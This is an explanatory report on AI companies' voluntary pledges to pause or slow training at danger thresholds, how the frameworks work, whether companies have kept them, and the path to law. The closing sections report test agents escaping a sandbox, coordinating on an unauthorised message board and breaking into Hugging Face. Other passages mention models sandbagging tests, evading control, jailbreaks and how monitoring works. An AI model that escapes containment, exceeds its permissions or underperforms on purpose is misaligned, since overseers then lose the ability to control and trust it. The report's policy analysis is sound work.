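# Voluntary pledges by AI companies to stop or slow training when models become dangerous, and how they could become law

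## What have AI companies promised to do if their models become dangerous?

Since 2023, twelve companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have published policies on what they will do if one of their models could cause a catastrophe. In these policies, generally called safety frameworks, a company typically promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to add protections when it finds them. Most of the companies also set conditions under which they would stop developing or releasing a model. No law required these policies when the first companies published them.

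### Frontier models and the harms in question

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 are ordinary now, but lawmakers need a fixed threshold. They usually base it on computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Companies that train frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are called frontier developers, or "labs" for short.

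A developer first trains a model by running a very large body of text and other data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Later rounds of training shape the model's behaviour. For instance, people rate its answers, and the developer trains it on the ratings. A company releases, or deploys, a model when it puts the model into a product, sells access to it over the internet, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that once the weights are published, other people can use and modify the model without the developer's oversight.

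A company gives up much more by promising not to train a dangerous model than by promising only not to release it. Under the second promise, it can still build the model and use it in-house, and thieves could still steal the weights.

The frameworks deal mainly with a short list of severe harms, including help with making weapons. Few people know how to make a biological or chemical weapon, and only a tiny number of those would want to. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the thinking behind the early frameworks and later joined Anthropic, argues in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that a capable enough model could give expert advice to anyone who did want to. This was speculation when he wrote it. Bengio and colleagues report that, a year later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each put extra protections on new models because their own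 tests could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon.

Cyberattack is another danger, with firmer evidence behind it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the American nonprofit grades AI companies, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance.

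Loss of control is the hardest harm to picture. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an AI system evading its creators' control and acquiring resources on its own to copy itself and amass power. Nothing on that scale has happened, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases among the risks that have gone from hypothetical to documented.

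### Promises and rules

A company can largely decide for itself whether to keep a voluntary promise. It may lose reputation, staff or customers if it breaks the promise, but no authority is responsible for enforcing it, and the company can usually rewrite it. A binding rule comes from a legislature or a regulator, applies even to companies that never agreed to it, and carries a penalty for violations.

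The United States now has both binding rules and voluntary pledges. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million. The White House still relies on voluntary agreements. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported in December 2026 that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of that month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. None of the published deadlines concerns stopping training. The companies face no penalty for missing either date, and they have not set a date by which the auditors must finish.

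### If-then commitments, pauses and slowdowns

Most frameworks rest on the if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place". In Karnofsky's example, a model can talk a malicious amateur through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The company may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help. It may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A company that cannot meet these conditions should not release or even store the model until it can. The commitment adds no burden for models without the dangerous ability, which is much of its appeal to companies.

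In a pause pledge, a company promises that if a model gains a dangerous ability before adequate safeguards exist, it will not train or release a stronger model until they do. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework graded dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI promised to develop a model further only if it scored "high" or below with safeguards in place, so it would have to stop developing a model that was still "critical". Anthropic also committed to pausing both training and release where its safeguards required it. Google DeepMind's pledge allowed an alternative to pausing. If a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would put development or release on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

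A slowdown pledge limits the rate of progress without stopping it. For example, a lab could promise to wait a month after finishing the safety tests on one model before starting to train the next. The lab would wait whether or not anyone found a dangerous ability, so the pledge would also delay dangers that the tests miss.

In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Neither endorsement was a pledge to do so, and no company offered to go first. The Future of Life Institute notes that the support was conditional on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time and on terms that others could verify.

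### From the open letter to Seoul

The idea of a pause reached the general public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, who included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. No lab stopped. Unlike the promises that came later, the letter called for an immediate halt regardless of any model's test results.

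In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release to find weaknesses, share information about risks with one another and with governments, and protect unreleased weights against theft. They also promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. Finally, they promised to research AI's risks to society and use AI on society's greatest problems. None of the commitments set a threshold for when a model would be too dangerous, or required a company to stop training. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

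Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. It had developed the policy with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic based the design on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms. Models with greater abilities are assigned to higher AI safety levels, which have stricter security and operating rules. METR published a general proposal for such policies the same month. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The companies revise these documents over time. METR's *Published company policies* lists versions of Anthropic's policy from 1.0 to 3.4, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause with version 3.0, in February 2026.

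On 21 May 2024, at a summit that the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Until then, this had been the practice of three American and British labs. The framework had to set out the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and how the company would stay below them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which contains the broadest pause pledge the industry has made. In extreme cases, the signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" when no safeguard can bring the risks under their thresholds.

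That is strong language, but the rest of the text gives the companies a lot of say over when it applies. Each company sets its own thresholds. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but need not follow it. The company also judges for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient, and it may change its approach as long as it publishes its reasons. The signatories did agree that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they did not say who should make that assessment.

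### Who has a framework

The number of Seoul signatories later rose to twenty. The latest count, made in September 2026 in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), found that twelve developers had published a framework, the same number as in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The other eight signatories had published nothing that METR counted, although IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

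Four of the nine leading companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026 had no full published framework: Mistral of France and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu.ai) had signed the Seoul commitments.

Some companies published a framework without promising to stop development. METR compared the twelve frameworks in 2025, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) repeats the results. Nine contained thresholds for dangerous abilities, and nine contained conditions for halting release. Only eight contained conditions for halting development, which the Seoul clause plainly covers. The comparison predates Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge.

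### Frameworks as a trial run for law

The people who designed these policies did not expect companies to regulate themselves permanently. Paul Christiano, who founded the research group that METR grew out of, wrote in *Thoughts on Responsible Scaling Policies and Regulation* (October 2023) that voluntary policies would not be enough, and that a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further if the world could agree to one. He supported the policies anyway because he believed they made effective regulation more likely. He wrote that he would have serious reservations if he believed they made it harder.

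Karnofsky gives a fuller account of how voluntary pledges were supposed to lead to regulation. In 2023 nobody knew how to test whether a model could help a bioterrorist, or how much security its weights needed, so a legislature writing detailed rules would have been guessing. Companies could try out tests and safeguards quickly, drop what did not work, and leave regulators with practices that had already been tried. The approach was also politically attractive, because people who thought the danger imminent and people who thought it remote could both accept a promise that took effect only if the danger appeared. In September 2024 Karnofsky sketched a timetable: more voluntary commitments over the next one to two years, then formal industry standards and outside audits, with regulation perhaps in as little as two years.

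Others said much the same at Seoul. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Bengio welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the plan could fail. He did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he thought regulators should eventually set stricter rules than developers would set for themselves. Careless companies would gain ground if only the careful ones kept their promises, so he suggested that early commitments include an escape clause for when a rival who ignored the rules was close to building a more capable model. He also warned that AI might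 advance faster than the trial.

The forecast has held up rather well on timing. California passed SB 53 a year after Karnofsky wrote, and New York followed in December 2025 with a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements. The California law partly continues the experiment. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it lets companies design their own risk management and requires them to disclose the evidence, so that later policy can draw on it.

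The trial's designers expected companies to strengthen their frameworks as they revised them, but Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The coding relied on a language model, with no second human coder. Some of the discarded promises may also have been unworkable, which a trial is meant to reveal. Even so, a legislator who copies the current versions into law will enact weaker promises than the companies first made.

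## How does a pledge to stop at a danger threshold work?

A pledge to stop takes effect only after someone has decided which dangers to look for, how much ability is too much, whether a particular model has that ability, and whether the safeguards are good enough to continue. In the leading frameworks, the company that wants to release the model makes nearly all of these decisions itself.

### Naming the risk and setting the threshold

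Each company first chooses which harms to watch for. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an ability gets full attention only if it meets five criteria. The model must have a plausible route to causing the harm, and the ability must be measurable. The harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be a harm that people could not already cause with older tools, such as those of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

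Three kinds of ability currently qualify: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also tracked persuasion until April 2025, when it decided that it did not fit the criteria and moved it to its ordinary usage policies. Google DeepMind still tracks "harmful manipulation". A company's pledge to stop covers only the abilities on its list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has no threshold for cyberattack, despite the hacking ability of the company's Mythos model.

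The company then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers action. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause a given harm and sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities the model would need. OpenAI uses two levels. A model has "High" biological ability if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. Its ability is "Critical" if it could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models with High ability, and during development as well for those with Critical ability.

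Thresholds for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, are particularly hard to write. Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, to two years' progress in one, and automated research was plausibly a substantial cause. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double speed would then bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). OpenAI's critical threshold is either a superhuman research agent or a pace, sustained for several months, at which a new model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. On speed alone, a lab could cross Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's.

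### Testing the model

Testing begins while the company is still developing the model. Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert level below the real threshold, so that a model doesn't reach the threshold unnoticed between tests. It does a full assessment before first releasing a new model outside the company. Later versions need another only if they are materially more capable.

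A useful test measures what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools. The company starts with automated tests, for which it sets warning scores in advance. It can follow them with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's leaders, reviews the scores along with the other evidence. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that it needs more study. At Google DeepMind, an alert leads to closer analysis. The company may then add protections or, if it judges that the danger is still distant, adjust the alert level.

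### Safeguards and the decision to continue

A model that crosses a threshold needs protection against misuse and theft. A company can reduce misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers, monitoring its users and limiting its most dangerous functions to vetted users. It can reduce the risk of theft by restricting access to the model's weights. OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model's own unauthorised actions before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber ability.

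Someone must then judge the risk that remains. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it. Google DeepMind looks for an "acceptable" level and considers what other public models can do. If a rival model is equally capable and poorly protected, Google DeepMind may reason that releasing its own adds little danger.

Senior management makes the final decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate can accept the remaining risk without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group, but the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. If their case depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors.

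### Anthropic's third safety level, May 2025

Anthropic's activation of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) illustrates the whole procedure. ASL-3 was a stricter set of safeguards than the company's models had needed until then. One trigger was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use biological or chemical weapons. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy let it keep the ordinary safeguards only if it could show that a model was far enough from the threshold.

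In spring 2025 Anthropic tested a new model, Claude Opus 4, with virology tasks, attacks by experts and a trial with human volunteers. The volunteers had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others also had a version of the model without its safeguards. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. A group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, averaged 42%. The groups were small, and someone with a good written plan would still be far from having a working weapon.

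Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out for Opus 4. Under its policy, that was enough to activate ASL-3, even though it had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It did so as a precaution on 22 May 2025 and released Opus 4 the same day. It kept Sonnet 4 at the lower level and judged that Opus 4 did not need the level above ASL-3.

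The safeguards largely followed a plan that Anthropic had published in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) reproduces it in a log of changes to the policy. The plan had four layers:

- access rules, with exemptions for vetted users who had a legitimate need
- classifiers, which are separate AI models that check questions and answers as they pass and can block dangerous ones
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model
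- a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions

At launch the classifiers focused on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, so most users would seldom notice them. Anthropic also reported more than a hundred security controls to protect the weights. For example, it required two people to authorise access and limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a very large file hard to steal unnoticed.

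Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the change, it did not require protection against any sophisticated insiders or any insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is plausible, but the timing shows how easily a company can loosen a requirement just before it has to meet it.

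Anthropic never had to stop, because the safeguards were ready when the model was. The prospect of stopping seems to have served mainly as a deadline for building them. Anthropic calls this kind of "forcing function" a past success of the policy. The case did not show what the company would have done if the model had been finished before the safeguards.

### What the current frameworks require

The frameworks differ most on whether a company that lacks a required safeguard must stop training or only withhold release. The table below covers seven of the twelve companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The last four rows describe versions from 2025, and some of those companies have since revised theirs.

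| Company and version | Risks covered | Main threshold | Must training stop? | Who decides or can waive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | AI replaces all of Anthropic's researchers or doubles the pace of AI progress | Only in two cases: Anthropic has a clear lead, or its safeguards trail those of rivals that have all contained the risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board approves changes to the policy |
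| OpenAI, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cyber; self-improvement | "Critical" ability in any category | Yes, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards; at "High", only release must wait | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; manipulation; automated research and misalignment | A "Critical Capability Level" in any category | Not for lack of safeguards on use; security of the weights must be adequate | The company's own governance bodies |
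| Meta, February 2025 | Cyber; chemical and biological | The model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack | Yes, if Meta cannot reduce the risk | Senior leadership |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; autonomy | "High" or "critical" risk | Yes, if Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce the risk | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; automated research | A critical capability in any category | No, only release | Senior executives |
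| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | Test scores, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests | No | Not specified |

Google DeepMind's wording has the most practical effect. If a model crosses a weapons threshold, the company may keep training it and using it internally without safeguards against misuse, as long as the company considers the model's weights secure. This is defensible if the danger comes only from outside users, but it would do little about a model that causes harm during development. For automated research, Google DeepMind requires safeguards before high-risk internal use, but not before further training.

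Anthropic introduced its two conditions in version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the general promise to pause. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. OpenAI keeps the clearest duty to halt, though it may lower its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Both companies also have frameworks, separate from these policies, for their duties under Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) published its framework in May 2026.

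### OpenAI's critical threshold, August 2026

OpenAI's pledge to halt applies until the company has *specified* safeguards that would meet the critical standard. It had not specified them when it published the pledge in April 2025, and it expected to update its framework before any model became that dangerous.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It paused the internal activities that did not yet meet new, stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the weights, but did not halt all work on the model.

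OpenAI had already slowed down for another reason. In July, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the latest models' reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while smaller-scale training continued.

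The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. It had also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

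The delay was real and came at some loss to the company, which sceptics of these policies might not have expected. But OpenAI itself decided what to pause and when to resume, and the two-week stop followed a break-in rather than a test score. The promised update to the framework was also late. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the document.

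### Weak points in the design

Whether a threshold has been crossed can depend on how terms such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "many" are interpreted. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research twice within five months of introducing it. In April 2026 it clarified that "doubling" referred to AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI was speeding up research dramatically but other obstacles kept the overall pace from rising. Anthropic concedes in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

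Tests can also miss abilities. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as showing the least a model can do, since users later find better ways to prompt it and better tools to connect it to. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It considered the resulting risk low. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. OpenAI's policy in that case is to find a way around the problem or, failing that, to assume the highest ability the model might plausibly be hiding.

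As models improve, proving that they are safe gets harder. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds at the time, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic also dropped the old threshold's requirement to argue that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

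Many checks come too late for models that a company uses internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any decision about release. OpenAI admits that its monitoring had not covered all training and testing in which models used tools. It now monitors all such work for its most capable models, and estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis of an internal model within 30 days of finding that it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. The company could therefore use the model for weeks before anyone outside learns of the danger.

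None of the three leading frameworks gives a number for how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's standard is to "sufficiently minimize" risk, Google DeepMind's is "acceptable" risk, and Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument". Two safety teams could therefore read the same results, disagree about releasing the model, and both be following the rules. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that OpenAI's document commits the company to little because it does not state how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version of that policy an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

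The vagueness matters more because the company has a stake in whether its model is judged to have crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic argued for changing its policy partly because the company had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. An outside judge would weaken that incentive. Milder consequences for crossing a threshold would also weaken it, but they would take away much of the pledge's force.

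### The dispute of 2023

Critics saw several of these problems within weeks of the first policy. The debate began in October 2023, when Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended such policies in an essay called *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*. He supported pausing, but thought that the open letter of that March had left out the essential part, the conditions for resuming training. A responsible scaling policy includes them, since the company stops when a model reaches a defined danger and resumes when it has defined protections. Like Karnofsky, he expected companies to accept such a conditional promise more readily, and governments to build on it.

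Hubinger's case depended on tests finding dangerous abilities in time. He believed they generally would if testers could retrain a model to show its abilities. He thought it much harder to show that a model capable of harm would not cause it.

Siméon Campos, who founded the French nonprofit SaferAI, replied later that month in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He argued that in established risk management, an organisation first states the highest probability of a given harm it will accept, and then shows that the risk stays below that level. Anthropic, he wrote, had defined abilities and safeguards without giving the probability of catastrophe it was willing to accept, so no outsider could check whether the safeguards were enough. He also feared that the reassuring name would persuade politicians that the companies had the problem under control.

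The defenders' best reply on numbers is that nobody had a sound way to calculate them. Anthropic gave a similar reason in October 2024 for dropping a fixed safety margin from its tests, writing that the science was not mature enough for confident predictions. Campos had the better argument on this point, because immature science explains why a company might not trust a precise figure but not how it can be confident that the remaining risk is acceptable.

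Hubinger was right that a company would sometimes delay a valuable model under conditions it had set in advance, as OpenAI did with Astra. He also expected companies to say clearly what would end a pause. In August 2026 OpenAI said it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before restarting its largest training run, but did not say how much.

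## Have the companies kept their promises?

AI companies have mostly kept the promises that required little of them. There is much weaker evidence that they have kept more demanding ones, such as protecting model weights or stopping development, and outsiders often cannot tell whether they have.

### The White House commitments

The most detailed check covers the eight commitments that companies began making to the White House in July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed: seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point for an item if it had published evidence of compliance by the end of 2024. Two researchers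 scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%, and Apple scored 13.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%) and Google (76.7%). Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so the researchers doubt that a two-month head start explains the gap. They suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, a high score partly reflects what a company would have done without signing.

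Companies scored highest on their commitment to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92.2%. This average is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and many of those received the points automatically. The other half averaged 83.9%, still the highest score for any commitment.

The companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but only 17% fits their scores for individual companies. The next lowest average, 34.4%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

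Scores on individual items vary even more. All sixteen companies published what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information about risks with the government, and only they had tested their models for every risk on the White House's list. OpenAI had the top score but lost points for not adequately reporting its model's limitations or suitable uses.

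A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise, because a zero means that the researchers found no published evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies have good reasons to keep their security details secret. Some signatories also built few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect.

Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also cannot show whether companies would stop training when a model became dangerous, because none of the eight commitments required that.

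### How the frameworks score

The safety frameworks contain promises to stop, and Siméon Campos's nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve of the frameworks in December 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the strictness of the criteria only partly explains the low scores.

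Most companies scored close to zero on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has identified yet. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. For loss of control, companies typically described research they wanted to do instead of safeguards they would use. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a senior officer responsible for risk.

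Campos co-wrote the study and helped write the scheme its criteria follow. A low score is therefore partly a restatement of his 2023 objection, and a company could reject his scheme and still be careful.

Most of the companies qualified their promises to take serious steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company that has promised only to consider a pause can carry on training without breaking its promise.

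The study grades what companies have written, not what they do. A company might ignore an excellent framework, or have a poor one but take precautions it has never written down.

Broader rankings cover more than the frameworks in an attempt to get around this problem. The newest is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. An earlier edition had 33 indicators in six areas, according to Stelling and colleagues. Outside graders still depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. They can reliably tell when a promised document is missing, as they did with Mistral and Z.ai, but they are much less able to tell whether a company follows a document it has published.

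### Missed deadlines and disputed duties

Anyone can check one promise in the Seoul commitments, which was to publish a safety framework before the French summit of February 2025. By METR's count, eight of the twenty eventual signatories still have not published one. Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, so most of the companies that have one published it in 2025 or later.

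Other companies changed promises they had published. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before applying it to Claude Opus 4 and later withdrew its general promise to pause. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of severe risks.

None of these changes broke a rule, because the companies had reserved the right to revise their policies. Stelling and colleagues point out that unless a company logs its changes and gives reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has sensibly corrected its policy or weakened it. Outsiders know about the eight days because Anthropic logs and explains its changes.

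The best-documented accusation of an outright breach concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cyber ability. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against a model's own unauthorised actions before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had skipped these safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the alleged violation could expose the company to millions of dollars in penalties.

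OpenAI replied that it had to apply these safeguards only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work for long periods without direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

The framework can be read either way on whether OpenAI had to produce a safety report, and in practice the company's own reading prevailed. In the framework's table of risks, the description of the danger includes the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the list of required safeguards beside it has no such condition. A separate passage favours OpenAI's reading, because it calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with High ability in some area.

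### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model that it could have sold. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts that on 7 April the company disclosed the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which had exploited flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software before attackers had anything comparable.

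The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic's concern therefore had some basis, even if the restriction was also good publicity.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company made this decision case by case. The decision suggests that Anthropic is willing to give up sales, but also that a company's judgement at the time can matter more than its written thresholds.

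The restriction was short and applied to release, not training. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the new model's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's pause came after a security breach had already happened. In July 2026 the company was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in a "sandbox", a computing environment with no internet access. The agents ran on the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. They exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of the sandbox, then broke into Hugging Face.

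METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on a message board they had no permission to use. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas early accounts had described an attempt to steal its answers.

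OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, shut it down and disclosed it the next day. The company later disabled the prototype, according to *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* in Hürriyet Daily News.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. According to its technical report, as summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw in late May that models were reaching the internet from the sandbox, and an alert in June did not stop the test. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

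These warnings are the strongest evidence against relying on a company's own decision to stop. OpenAI had the information it needed in May, but its framework based the duty to halt on a model's measured ability and did not require a halt when a model left its sandbox.

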